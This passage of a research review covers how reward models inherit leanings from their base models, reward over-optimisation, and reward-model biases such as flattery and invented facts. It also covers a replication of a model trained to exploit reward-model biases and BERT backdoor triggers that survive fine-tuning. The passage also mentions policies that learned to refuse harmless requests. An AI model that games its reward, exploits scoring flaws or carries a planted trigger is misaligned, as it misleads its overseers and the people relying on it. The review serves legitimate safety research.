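where every probability also depends on the prompt and the responses. Training usually checks only whether the verdict is correct, so a model can learn to reach the right verdict after a critique that doesn't support it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to train the individual judgements within the critique as well, which made them more accurate and produced better models when used as a source of rewards. Without such training, a critique that correctly names Canberra as the capital shows that the model can still recall the fact, but the verdict may depend on something else, such as length.

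## Reward models built on different base models

A reward model may also score responses according to preferences it got from its base model rather than from the people who compared responses for its training. Researchers have tested this by comparing reward models trained on the same preference data but built on different base models. In the most detailed comparison, Christian and colleagues trace a difference between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma back to pretraining. They have good evidence that reward models inherit something from their base models, but nearly all of it concerns one-word answers.

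### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. This exhaustive token search is sure to find the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. It takes about 128,000 scores for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma 2. They also checked the probabilities that ordinary chat models gave to each token, but the most probable tokens were mostly openings such as "The" and "A".

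The same developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma, with 2 billion weights, gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). The one built on Llama, with 3 billion weights, scored "freedom" above "love" and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The lowest scores differed even more. The Gemma-based model gave them to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave most of them to fragments of computer code. Since the preference data were the same, the base models are a more likely cause of this contrast than the one the 2025 paper gives, which is that one model was trained for harmlessness and the other for helpfulness.

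Across all ten models, sharing a base model explained about 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. Similarity in their positions on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, explained far more. Once the analysis included leaderboard position, the effect of the base model was no longer significant at the 5% level. The two factors are hard to separate because three of the four Gemma-based models were in the top five, while all six Llama-based models were between 10th and 20th.

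### Words about achievement and words about relationships

For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues replaced the informal contrast between "love" and "freedom" with published word lists. Psychologists use the term agency for a concern with individual goals, and communion for a concern with relationships. An existing dictionary lists words for each, such as "success" and "ability" for agency and "friends" and "family" for communion. It gives many of them only as stems, so the researchers completed these by hand. (Automatic completion would have turned "win" into "winter".)

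They also wrote 54 prompts, 27 asking for the best thing and 27 for the worst. Each set of 27 combines three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word. They then ranked the listed words by the scores that each of ten leading reward models gave them. Four of the models were built on Gemma and six on Llama.

When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed for prompts about the worst thing. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there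 were no difference.

Llama-based models preferred agency words only relative to Gemma-based models. Both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

Model size could explain some of this. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The 54 prompts don't help separate the effect of size from that of family, because they are close paraphrases given to the same ten models. The comparisons of base models and the controlled training runs are better evidence that family matters.

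### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference, the base models should show it too. Christian and colleagues took the 82 listed nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies and ranked them by the probability each base model gave them as an answer. The chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B differed in the same way as the reward models, including the reversal for the worst thing, and so did the versions that had only been pretrained. With just two families, there is a fair chance that base models and reward models would lean the same way by luck. A stronger test would rank many families by their token probabilities and check whether their reward models fall in the same order.

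They then asked what reward would turn one model into the other. Suppose a developer trains a model π₁ by reinforcement learning on a reward r. For a prompt x, training looks for the probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π₁(y|x)],

where both sums run over the possible answers y. The first sum is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. Setting the derivative for each probability to zero, while keeping the total at 1, gives the trained model

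π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The remaining term, β log(π₂/π₁), is the implicit reward. The formula works for any two models that give every answer some probability, even if π₂ wasn't trained from π₁, so it can describe a reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

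In practice, the raw ratio puts junk at the top of the ranking. A model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens that neither model would ever use as an answer, and their tiny probabilities can differ by enormous factors. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the ratio by the average of the two probabilities. Writing p for the probability under π₁ and q for the probability under π₂, their score is

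½(p + q)(log q − log p).

Some invented probabilities show the effect:

| Token | p | q | log q − log p | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.48 |
| "Love" | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A code fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The raw ratio would make the code fragment the best answer by far, but the weighting reduces its score almost to zero and puts "Freedom" first.

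To check the weighted score, they trained Gemma 2 2B to answer such prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". They compared the model before and after training, using eight candidate formulas. The mixture-weighted formula put all ten words in its top ten when the prompt format matched the one used in training, and no other formula did better when the formats differed.

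With the small Gemma model as π₁ and the small Llama model as π₂, "Freedom" had the highest score in the shared vocabulary. "Love" had the second lowest, above a pair of asterisks used for bold type. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 chat models with seven Llama 3 chat models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. In every pairing, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. This addresses much of the concern about size, although the pairings involve only ten models from two families.

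The gap between the two words also tended to grow with model size. Compared with the same small Llama model, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 with the smallest Gemma model to 0.83 with the middle one and 1.29 with the largest. Llama's probability for "Freedom" is the same in all three comparisons, so the score rose because the larger Gemma models gave the word a lower probability. That may reflect a weaker preference for freedom, or only that the larger models concentrate their probability on fewer answers.

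The implicit reward is best understood as a summary of how two models' word choices differ. Razin and colleagues found that rewards computed from token probabilities can fail badly on paraphrases, so a ranking of single words may not hold for longer answers with the same meaning.

### Training on identical preferences

The best evidence of inheritance comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference pairs, loss and settings for both. They trained with LoRA for two passes through the data and saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps. One of the two datasets, from the company Skywork, has about 77,000 pairs. The other, Unified Feedback, has about 850,000, of which they used between 13,000 and 106,000.

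During training on the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four, and stabilised about a third of the way through. The preference data brought the models closer together by reducing each one's original leaning. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

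More data reduced the final gap between Llama and Gemma, whichever dataset was used. Closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, which is more than the whole Skywork dataset contains. The runs with larger datasets also had more training steps, from about 1,600 to about 13,000. But the number of distinct preferences probably matters more than the number of steps, since thousands of further steps on the Skywork data didn't close the gap.

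The reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion words even more than Gemma's did. This leaning didn't weaken during training on the Skywork data and, if anything, grew. After 106,000 pairs, Qwen's reward model still differed from the other two, so a developer can't assume that 100,000 pairs will be enough for an untested base model.

Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 preferences. Those models kept their language heads and were trained with an extra loss to protect their hidden states, which may also have preserved the base models' leanings. So a large dataset doesn't guarantee that the gap will close, but this result doesn't show how much data ordinary reward training would need to close it.

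These experiments don't show how the leaning survives the conversion. The word head is gone, so the hidden states must carry it. The mechanism that Razin and colleagues described could explain how, but nobody seems to have tested this. If "love" resembles preferred responses more closely in Gemma's hidden states than in Llama's, training on the same preference pairs should raise its score more in the Gemma-based model.

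The training settings may also have helped the leaning last, since LoRA with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ is fairly gentle. All the runs started from chat models, so their results can't be used to separate the effects of pretraining from those of chat training. The main evidence that the difference began before chat training is the token probabilities of the pretrained versions.

### Value trade-offs in models that write

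Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in models that learn to write preferred responses. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, they studied how models balance honesty against kindness. In a typical question, someone bakes a cake and asks a friend how it tasted. The friend privately rates the cake from one to five stars, and the model chooses what the friend would say from eight options, including "not amazing".

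They fitted the answers to an existing model of polite human speech, which gives each possible remark u a total utility

U(u) = ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u)

and makes the probability of choosing u proportional to exp(αU(u)). U_inf is high if the listener can work out the true rating, and U_soc is high if the remark makes the listener feel good. U_pre is high if the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The three ω weights describe how much the speaker cares about each aim, and α describes how consistently the speaker picks the best remark.

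Murthy and colleagues trained chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of two preference datasets. They did this separately with reinforcement learning from a reward model and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset mattered, but Qwen kept a higher weight on being informative than Llama did for every combination of dataset and method. As in the reward models, preference training changed the values without erasing the difference between the base models.

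One measure, the balance the models projected between honesty and kindness, did converge to a similar value in all four runs that used a reward model. Under DPO, by contrast, Qwen projected almost pure honesty while Llama kept some kindness. The convergence may have occurred because all four runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 and is one of the ten models that Christian and colleagues tested.

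The two studies' results for Qwen seem to conflict. The reward model built on Qwen had the strongest preference for words about relationships, but when Qwen chose what to say to the baker, it generally gave less weight than Llama to the listener's feelings. The models differ in size and purpose, and ranking the word "friends" highly isn't the same as being kind to a friend. Still, if the word rankings measured a general concern for relationships, one would expect Qwen to give the listener's feelings more weight than Llama did.

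### From single words to full answers

Reward models normally score whole responses, and small changes in form can matter more than the choice of word. In the 2025 study, the small Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56 and "miracle", which ranked about twenty places lower, a score of 3.86. Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring three-token answers and found that "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks scored 9.05. The asterisks raised the score by 4.49, more than six times the 0.70 difference between the two words.

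They also searched for longer answers and found similar themes. One of the highest-scoring strings included "authentic Love". That search used the small Gemma-based model, so it doesn't show that Llama- and Gemma-based models differ on longer answers.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) checks this more directly. Elle, who also worked on the other 2026 study, used the same one-word method on ten reward models to compare tokens found only in standard American English with tokens found only in other dialects, such as "wanna". The models scored the dialect tokens higher in isolation. In a second test, they scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem written in standard or African American English, and the preferred dialect depended on the task, with only small differences. The preference for isolated words therefore didn't predict the scores in context.

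But the second test compares scores across different prompts. Reward training doesn't make those scores comparable, so some of the differences Elle measured may be arbitrary. A better test would keep the prompt fixed and vary the dialect of the response.

Elle also found that starting from a chat version of Llama instead of the pretrained one changed the average gap from 0.41 points in favour of standard English to 0.19 points against it. Chat training can apparently reverse a bias as well as pass it on.

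*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on fuller answers. Three of them allow a rough comparison of the effect of the base model with that of the reward training. The table shows how often each model preferred a user's wrong suggestion on questions it could otherwise get right. It also shows how often each model preferred a correct maths solution to a wrong one, both when the correct solution was concise and when it was wordy.

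| Reward model | Base model | Preferred the user's wrong answer | Concise → wordy correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 75.2% → 67.7% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 84.9% → 71.0% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 81.2% → 56.2% |

The two Skywork models had the same training pipeline, and their rates of agreeing with a wrong user differed by 7 points. The two Llama-based models, one of which is a Skywork model, differed by more than 27 points. The pattern was the same for wordy solutions, which lowered accuracy by 7.5 and 13.9 points in the Skywork models and by 25 points in the third model. On these two biases, the reward training seems to matter more than the base model. Three models are too few to settle the question, and neither bias is about agency or communion.

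Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text that a particular language model would be likely to write. All five did to some extent, but the average correlation was only about 0.1. The two Llama-based models favoured the style of Qwen2.5 7B more than that of Llama 3.1 8B, so a reward model doesn't simply prefer the style of its own base.

The controlled runs used small models, which is another reason for caution. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that among reward models with 7 to 72 billion weights, all built on Qwen2.5, the larger ones were less easily swayed by style. A model with 2 or 3 billion weights may rely more on the associations of individual words than a larger one would. The public Gemma-based models with 27 billion weights showed the same leaning on one-word answers, so size doesn't remove it altogether, but nobody has repeated the controlled comparison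 at that size.

The starting model can matter in practice, even if single words are a poor guide to its effects. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that high-scoring reward models often failed to improve a chat model through reinforcement learning when the two started from different models. This happened even when both used the same vocabulary. The cause could be a difference in knowledge, style or values.

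### Preferences over words and goals

Llama-based reward models rank agency words higher than Gemma-based models do as answers about the best thing, but lower as answers about the worst. This reversal is the strongest reason to think that the reward models inherited more than a tendency to score certain words highly. The 2025 study also found that common words tended to score higher for both kinds of question, but a familiarity effect can't explain the reversal because it would raise a word's score whatever the question.

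Other results in the 2026 study look more like preferences for particular words than values. Christian and colleagues used a second dictionary, which covers moral themes such as care, authority and loyalty. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the best thing and as the worst. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher in both cases. A model that valued authority should rank it lower among the worst things, so these differences are hard to call values. Some of the top answers are also clearly not values. By the end of its training, the Qwen-based model gave its highest score for the greatest thing ever to the token "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently part of a word from software licences.

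Even the agency and communion results may come from a prediction rather than a preference. A base model's token probabilities reflect which answer it predicts. If Gemma learned from its training text that people usually answer this question with "love", its reward model could inherit that prediction without favouring love in any other setting.

A preference for a word can still affect other behaviour. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes using DPO to train 50 language models to prefer particular words. This raised the models' internal signal of whether they were on the right track when they used those words. When preferred words appeared in coding solutions, the models sometimes gave less explanation. A leaning in a reward model might have similar side effects, but these are far from a goal, because the models weren't choosing their answers to bring about a further outcome.

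Goal-like behaviour would have to appear in tasks that don't ask about values. For example, a researcher could give a reward model two equally good answers to someone deciding whether to move away from family for a better job, one in favour of moving and one against. A consistent difference between Llama- and Gemma-based models would show that the leaning affects advice. The researcher could then make the favoured answer worse, by adding a factual error or ignoring part of the request, and measure how much worse it can get before the model scores the other answer higher. A reward model that kept favouring worse answers in this way across many unrelated tasks would have something closer to a goal. The experiments so far show only that reward models score some words higher than others as answers to a question about the best thing in the world.

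## What happens when systems are optimised against a reward model

Training a language model (the policy) to write responses that a reward model scores highly exposes the reward model's errors far more thoroughly than any list of test questions. If the reward model gives slightly too much credit for length, the policy will tend to write increasingly long answers. Typically, response quality improves at first and then declines while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. Some of the errors behind it come from the preference labels and some from the base model, so studying them is another way to see what survives the conversion.

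### Quality rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation takes a very large number of quality judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of paying human annotators. This "gold" model, with 6 billion weights, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90% of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

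They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far either method had moved the policy, they used the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of new to old probabilities that appeared earlier as a penalty in reinforcement learning. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

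R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes the initial improvement and β the later damage. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling would give these results:

| Responses per prompt | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.80 |

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a gold score that peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5 and returns to zero when d is about 12.2. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. They warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

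For quality to decline, the reward model's errors must get worse as the responses become less like its training data. Longer answers might be better throughout the preference data, for example, but worse once they run to several pages. Random errors alone can't explain the decline. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A response that scores 4 points above average will then be, on average, only 2 points above average in true quality, so the policy still improves, but by less than its score does.

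Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more preference data also helped. Policy size made little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the limit seems to depend mainly on the reward model.

### What newer work adds

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

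√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation is wasted or harmful. Data raises this ceiling very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable improvement by about 41%.

They tested the data half of the rule with a gold model of 70 billion weights and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score, though a plain log M did about as well for the smallest reward model. Their proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. That can't be strictly true of reward models built from language models, and the ones in the experiment improved responses to prompts they had never seen. The rule may therefore hold for a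 reason other than the one in the proof.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate how much optimisation magnifies an error in the reward model. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ reweights responses by exp(score/λ), so a response that the reward model scores 0.5 too high becomes exp(0.5/λ) times more likely, relative to the others, than it should be. This factor is 2.7 for λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 when the penalty is weakened to λ = 0.05. An error too small to matter in an accuracy test can therefore largely determine what a strongly optimised policy produces.

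Collecting new preferences on the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model can reduce over-optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the optimisation into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to three would help as much as going from three to nine. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulations. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

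Optimisation can also create new faults in the policy. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. In several settings, responses whose reward had risen were more likely than responses overall to exploit the reward while failing a separate correctness check. Some models learned to refuse harmless requests, and others learned to use fixed templates.

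### Three sources of exploitable error

An exploitable error in a reward model can come from its preference labels, its base model or the way it handles instructions. Any of these could produce the same fault, such as a high score for flattery. Finding the fault doesn't show which one caused it, but a controlled comparison could.

| Source | Keep the same | Change | Result that would point to this source |
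|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts in the labels | Base model | Labels, so that length or flattery no longer predicts the chosen response | The error shrinks |
| Tendencies of the base model | Labels and training settings | Base model, or the random seed of its pretraining | The error changes |
| Obedience to instructions in the scored text | Wording, as far as possible | Whether a sentence addresses the evaluator or merely reports what someone said | The score changes only when the sentence addresses the evaluator |

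The sources can also interact. If annotators slightly prefer lists and the base model already represents lists prominently, the reward model might learn a strong preference for them.

### Length, flattery and formatting

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite responses, exaggerating one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority view with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data.

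On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. List formatting caused the least disagreement, about 15%, because people liked lists too. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

The labels explain some of this. When only one response in a training pair had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which seems too slight a preference to explain the reward models' strong preference for jargon. Something in the training or the base models must have amplified it. The published averages combine models built on Gemma and Llama, so they can't show how much the base model contributed.

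Bharadwaj and colleagues also changed the labels by adding pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature, then fine-tuned the reward models on them. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about 4 or 5 points for flattery and lists, where the training overcorrected. New labels can therefore reduce a bias, but this doesn't prove that the old labels caused it, because extra training could also suppress a tendency that came from the base model.

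Some errors are hard to trace to labels. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose biases, test them on a reward model and refine the most promising. They applied this method to a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. On questions about politics, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words instead of one. Annotators can't have seen many such answers, so the training data probably left the score for odd spacing undetermined, and it happened to come out high.

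The same reward model also gave higher scores to invented facts. When users asked about plausible events that had never happened, adding specific false details raised the score by an average of 2.52, which corresponds to a 93% probability of preferring the false version under the Bradley–Terry formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as the judge in place of people, preferred the false version only 16% of the time.

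### Errors that come from pretraining

The cleanest evidence that base models contribute exploitable errors comes from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes. The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of web text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same human preferences with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

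The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed when one of them was used to pick the best of 64 summaries. The model that picked the summaries gave them an average score of 2.88, while other reward models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63 and models from other runs gave them 2.35.

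A rough estimate from these numbers is that 53% of the error comes from pretraining. The model that made the choice scored its own picks 0.53 higher than models from other pretraining runs did, and models from the same run shared 0.28 of this excess. The same calculation gives 41% to 73% for the other model sizes and for a second task, judging a helpful assistant. The share was smallest in the largest models on both tasks.

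Neither the labels nor the fine-tuning seed can explain these shared errors, because all the reward models trained on the same labels and the seed varied within each pretraining run as well as between runs. The most plausible explanation is that pretraining left differences in the hidden states that fine-tuning didn't remove, and that these affected scores mainly on unusual responses. The estimate is probably a lower bound on what the reward models inherited from pretraining, because all five runs used the same web text, and any tendency they all learned from it doesn't show up as a difference between them.

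If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should make them harder to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, either from five pretraining runs or from five fine-tunings of one pretraining run. They used reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, then compared the chosen summaries with the starting policy's. At the largest model size, the chosen summaries won 90.0% of the time with ensembles from separate pretraining runs, 87.3% with ensembles from one pretraining run, and 85.3% with single reward models.

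Reinforcement learning pushed the policies further. The table shows their final scores on the summary task with the weakest KL penalty, as measured by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. Policies that a strong penalty had kept close to their starting point scored between −0.7 and −1.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
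|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Different pretraining seeds helped the two smaller sizes a lot, but at 3 billion weights they had almost no advantage over different fine-tuning seeds. Together with the falling share of errors from pretraining, this suggests that the choice of seed may matter less in today's much larger models, though three sizes of an old model are too few to be confident.

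### Errors that ensembles share

Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds rewarded some undesirable behaviours. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the data, but roughly 50% of responses after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, except when the reward was for factual accuracy. In that case they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

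Annotators showed no preference for lists, so the lists don't seem to come from a simple shortcut in the labels. The labels may still have favoured something that often comes with lists, such as thoroughness. Alternatively, all the base models may have learned similar associations from the same web text.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging reward models can't remove errors the models share. As an ensemble grows, the true quality of a policy trained on it approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all possible reward models of that kind. Independent errors cancel in this average, but a shared bias remains. They didn't run experiments with ensembles.

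Nobody seems to have repeated the seed experiment with current models, which would require several expensive pretraining runs. The closest newer test, in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), uses base models from different developers. A Qwen model learned to solve school maths problems, and four models judged its solutions. Its reward was the average probability they gave to "Yes", on a log scale. Three of the judges, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, had frozen weights. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

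These judges had no preference training for the task, so their common weaknesses can't come from shared preference labels. But the fourth judge was the Qwen model itself, which changed as it trained. Some of the rise in reward could have come from that judge becoming more lenient rather than from solutions that fooled all four. Repeating the run with only the frozen judges would settle this.

### Instructions inside the text being scored

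A reward model usually starts from a chat model that has learned to follow instructions, so it may treat a sentence in a response as an instruction about how to score that response. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models did worse than their base models on most tests of which instructions to obey, so classifier training doesn't reliably remove this weakness. Those tests used the models as chatbots, though, and didn't measure whether instructions in the text being classified changed their labels.

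The comparison in the table above would show whether the reward model is following instructions or only reacting to certain words. To find out where any instruction-following came from, a researcher could train two reward models on the same preferences, one built from a model that has only been pretrained and the other from its chat version. If only the second reacted to sentences addressed to the evaluator, the behaviour must have come from instruction training and survived the removal of the head that predicts words.

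### How exploitation spreads in the policy

A policy that learns to exploit some of a reward model's biases may go on to exploit others. Marks and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a model trained to pursue known reward-model biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They then used DPO to train it to prefer responses that exploited more of these biases, but left out examples that involved five of them.

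The model also came to exploit the five held-out biases more often, so it had apparently learned something more general than a list of separate habits. Consistent with this, one internal feature was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. However, the feature also responded to unrelated technical text.

The spread to held-out biases depended on how the model was trained. Ordinary fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses made the model exploit those biases less often than before. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that some of the responses passed up chances to use a held-out bias, which taught the model not to use it. They also described a new bias in a news article within the prompt. This had only a small effect, with largely overlapping margins of error, whereas the model in the original experiment, a version of Claude Haiku, had shown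 a clearer effect.

The reward in the replication was a count of listed biases, not a score from a real reward model, and the policy had been given documents describing every bias in advance. A policy normally has to find a reward model's flaws by trial and error. The experiment shows that exploitation can generalise once a policy has been given information about what gets rewarded. It is not evidence that the reward model has goals or hidden abilities.

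### Surviving ability or imperfect learning

A reward model can be exploited even if none of the pretrained model's wider abilities survive. A program that counted words, for example, would reward long answers without understanding them. Less capable reward models seem easier to exploit. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more resistant, and since they trained every size on the same 90,000 labels, the number of labels can't explain the difference. Better hidden states from pretraining are a likely reason, though extra capacity may also have helped. Similarly, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length when they learned directly from preferences.

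Most exploitation is therefore better evidence that the reward model learned imperfectly than that it has hidden abilities. The seed experiment shows that something from pretraining survives, but it is weak evidence about abilities. Two pretraining runs that differ only in their random seed should produce models with similar abilities, so the differences that carried over into the reward models are probably arbitrary details of how each base model represents text.

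Invented facts may score highly because Llama 3.1 8B lacks the information that the events never happened, or because the reward model's hidden states contain this information but the score does not reflect it. A probe that distinguished real events from invented ones would support the second explanation. The best evidence of a surviving ability would be the reward model following instructions in the scored text, because it would have to understand them to do so.

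Researchers could measure the role of pretraining more directly by training a reward model of the same design from random weights on the same preferences. If policies optimised against the pretrained model improved more before their quality fell, its prior knowledge would be protecting it from exploitation. Any error that appeared only in the pretrained model would probably come from pretraining.

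## Whether implanted behaviours and goals pass into a classifier

Researchers can't easily tell what a classifier has inherited unless they know exactly what its base model contained. They can get round this by planting a behaviour in the base model, building a classifier from it, and checking whether the behaviour is still there. Most of this work comes from computer security and concerns triggers, which are words or other text features that switch on a planted behaviour. Triggers often still work after the conversion. Goals are much more complicated than triggers, and the evidence about goals is indirect.

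### Triggers planted before the conversion

Many developers download a base model from a public website and fine-tune it on their own data. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested whether fine-tuning on clean data would remove a trigger that someone else had planted in the model. They planted triggers in BERT, then fine-tuned it on clean data to judge the sentiment of film reviews or to detect toxic comments or spam. They measured the label flip rate. For toxicity detection, this was the share of toxic comments that the finished classifier called harmless when they contained the trigger.

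The most persistent triggers had flip rates of 100% for sentiment, 97% to 100% for toxicity and 58% to 60% for spam. Classifiers built from a clean BERT had rates of 4%, 7% and 0.4% for the same tasks. Performance on ordinary text hardly changed, except in one of the two spam runs, where it fell enough for any developer to notice. When fine-tuning used a learning rate 2.5 times as high and batches a quarter of the size, the flip rate for sentiment fell to between 50% and 63%.

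Kurita and colleagues planted their triggers using data from the classifier's own task or a similar one, so the behaviour that survived was already a way of classifying text. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, planted triggers without knowing the task. They tied each trigger to a fixed hidden state V, at the position a BERT classifier reads, instead of to a label. A new linear head then computes w·V + b for every text containing the trigger, so they all get the same label, though nobody can predict which one. After fine-tuning on clean data, changing the label took an average of 1 to 1.5 copies of a trigger on sentiment and abuse datasets, and five or six on two spam datasets, which had longer texts.

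*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested triggers of this kind in BERT on nine datasets. The table shows the percentage of the time that the triggers changed the label on five of them.

| Classifier | Clean base | Planted triggers, ordinary fine-tuning | Planted triggers, corrective fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.0 | 100.0 | 7.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 30.9 | 100.0 | 29.9 |
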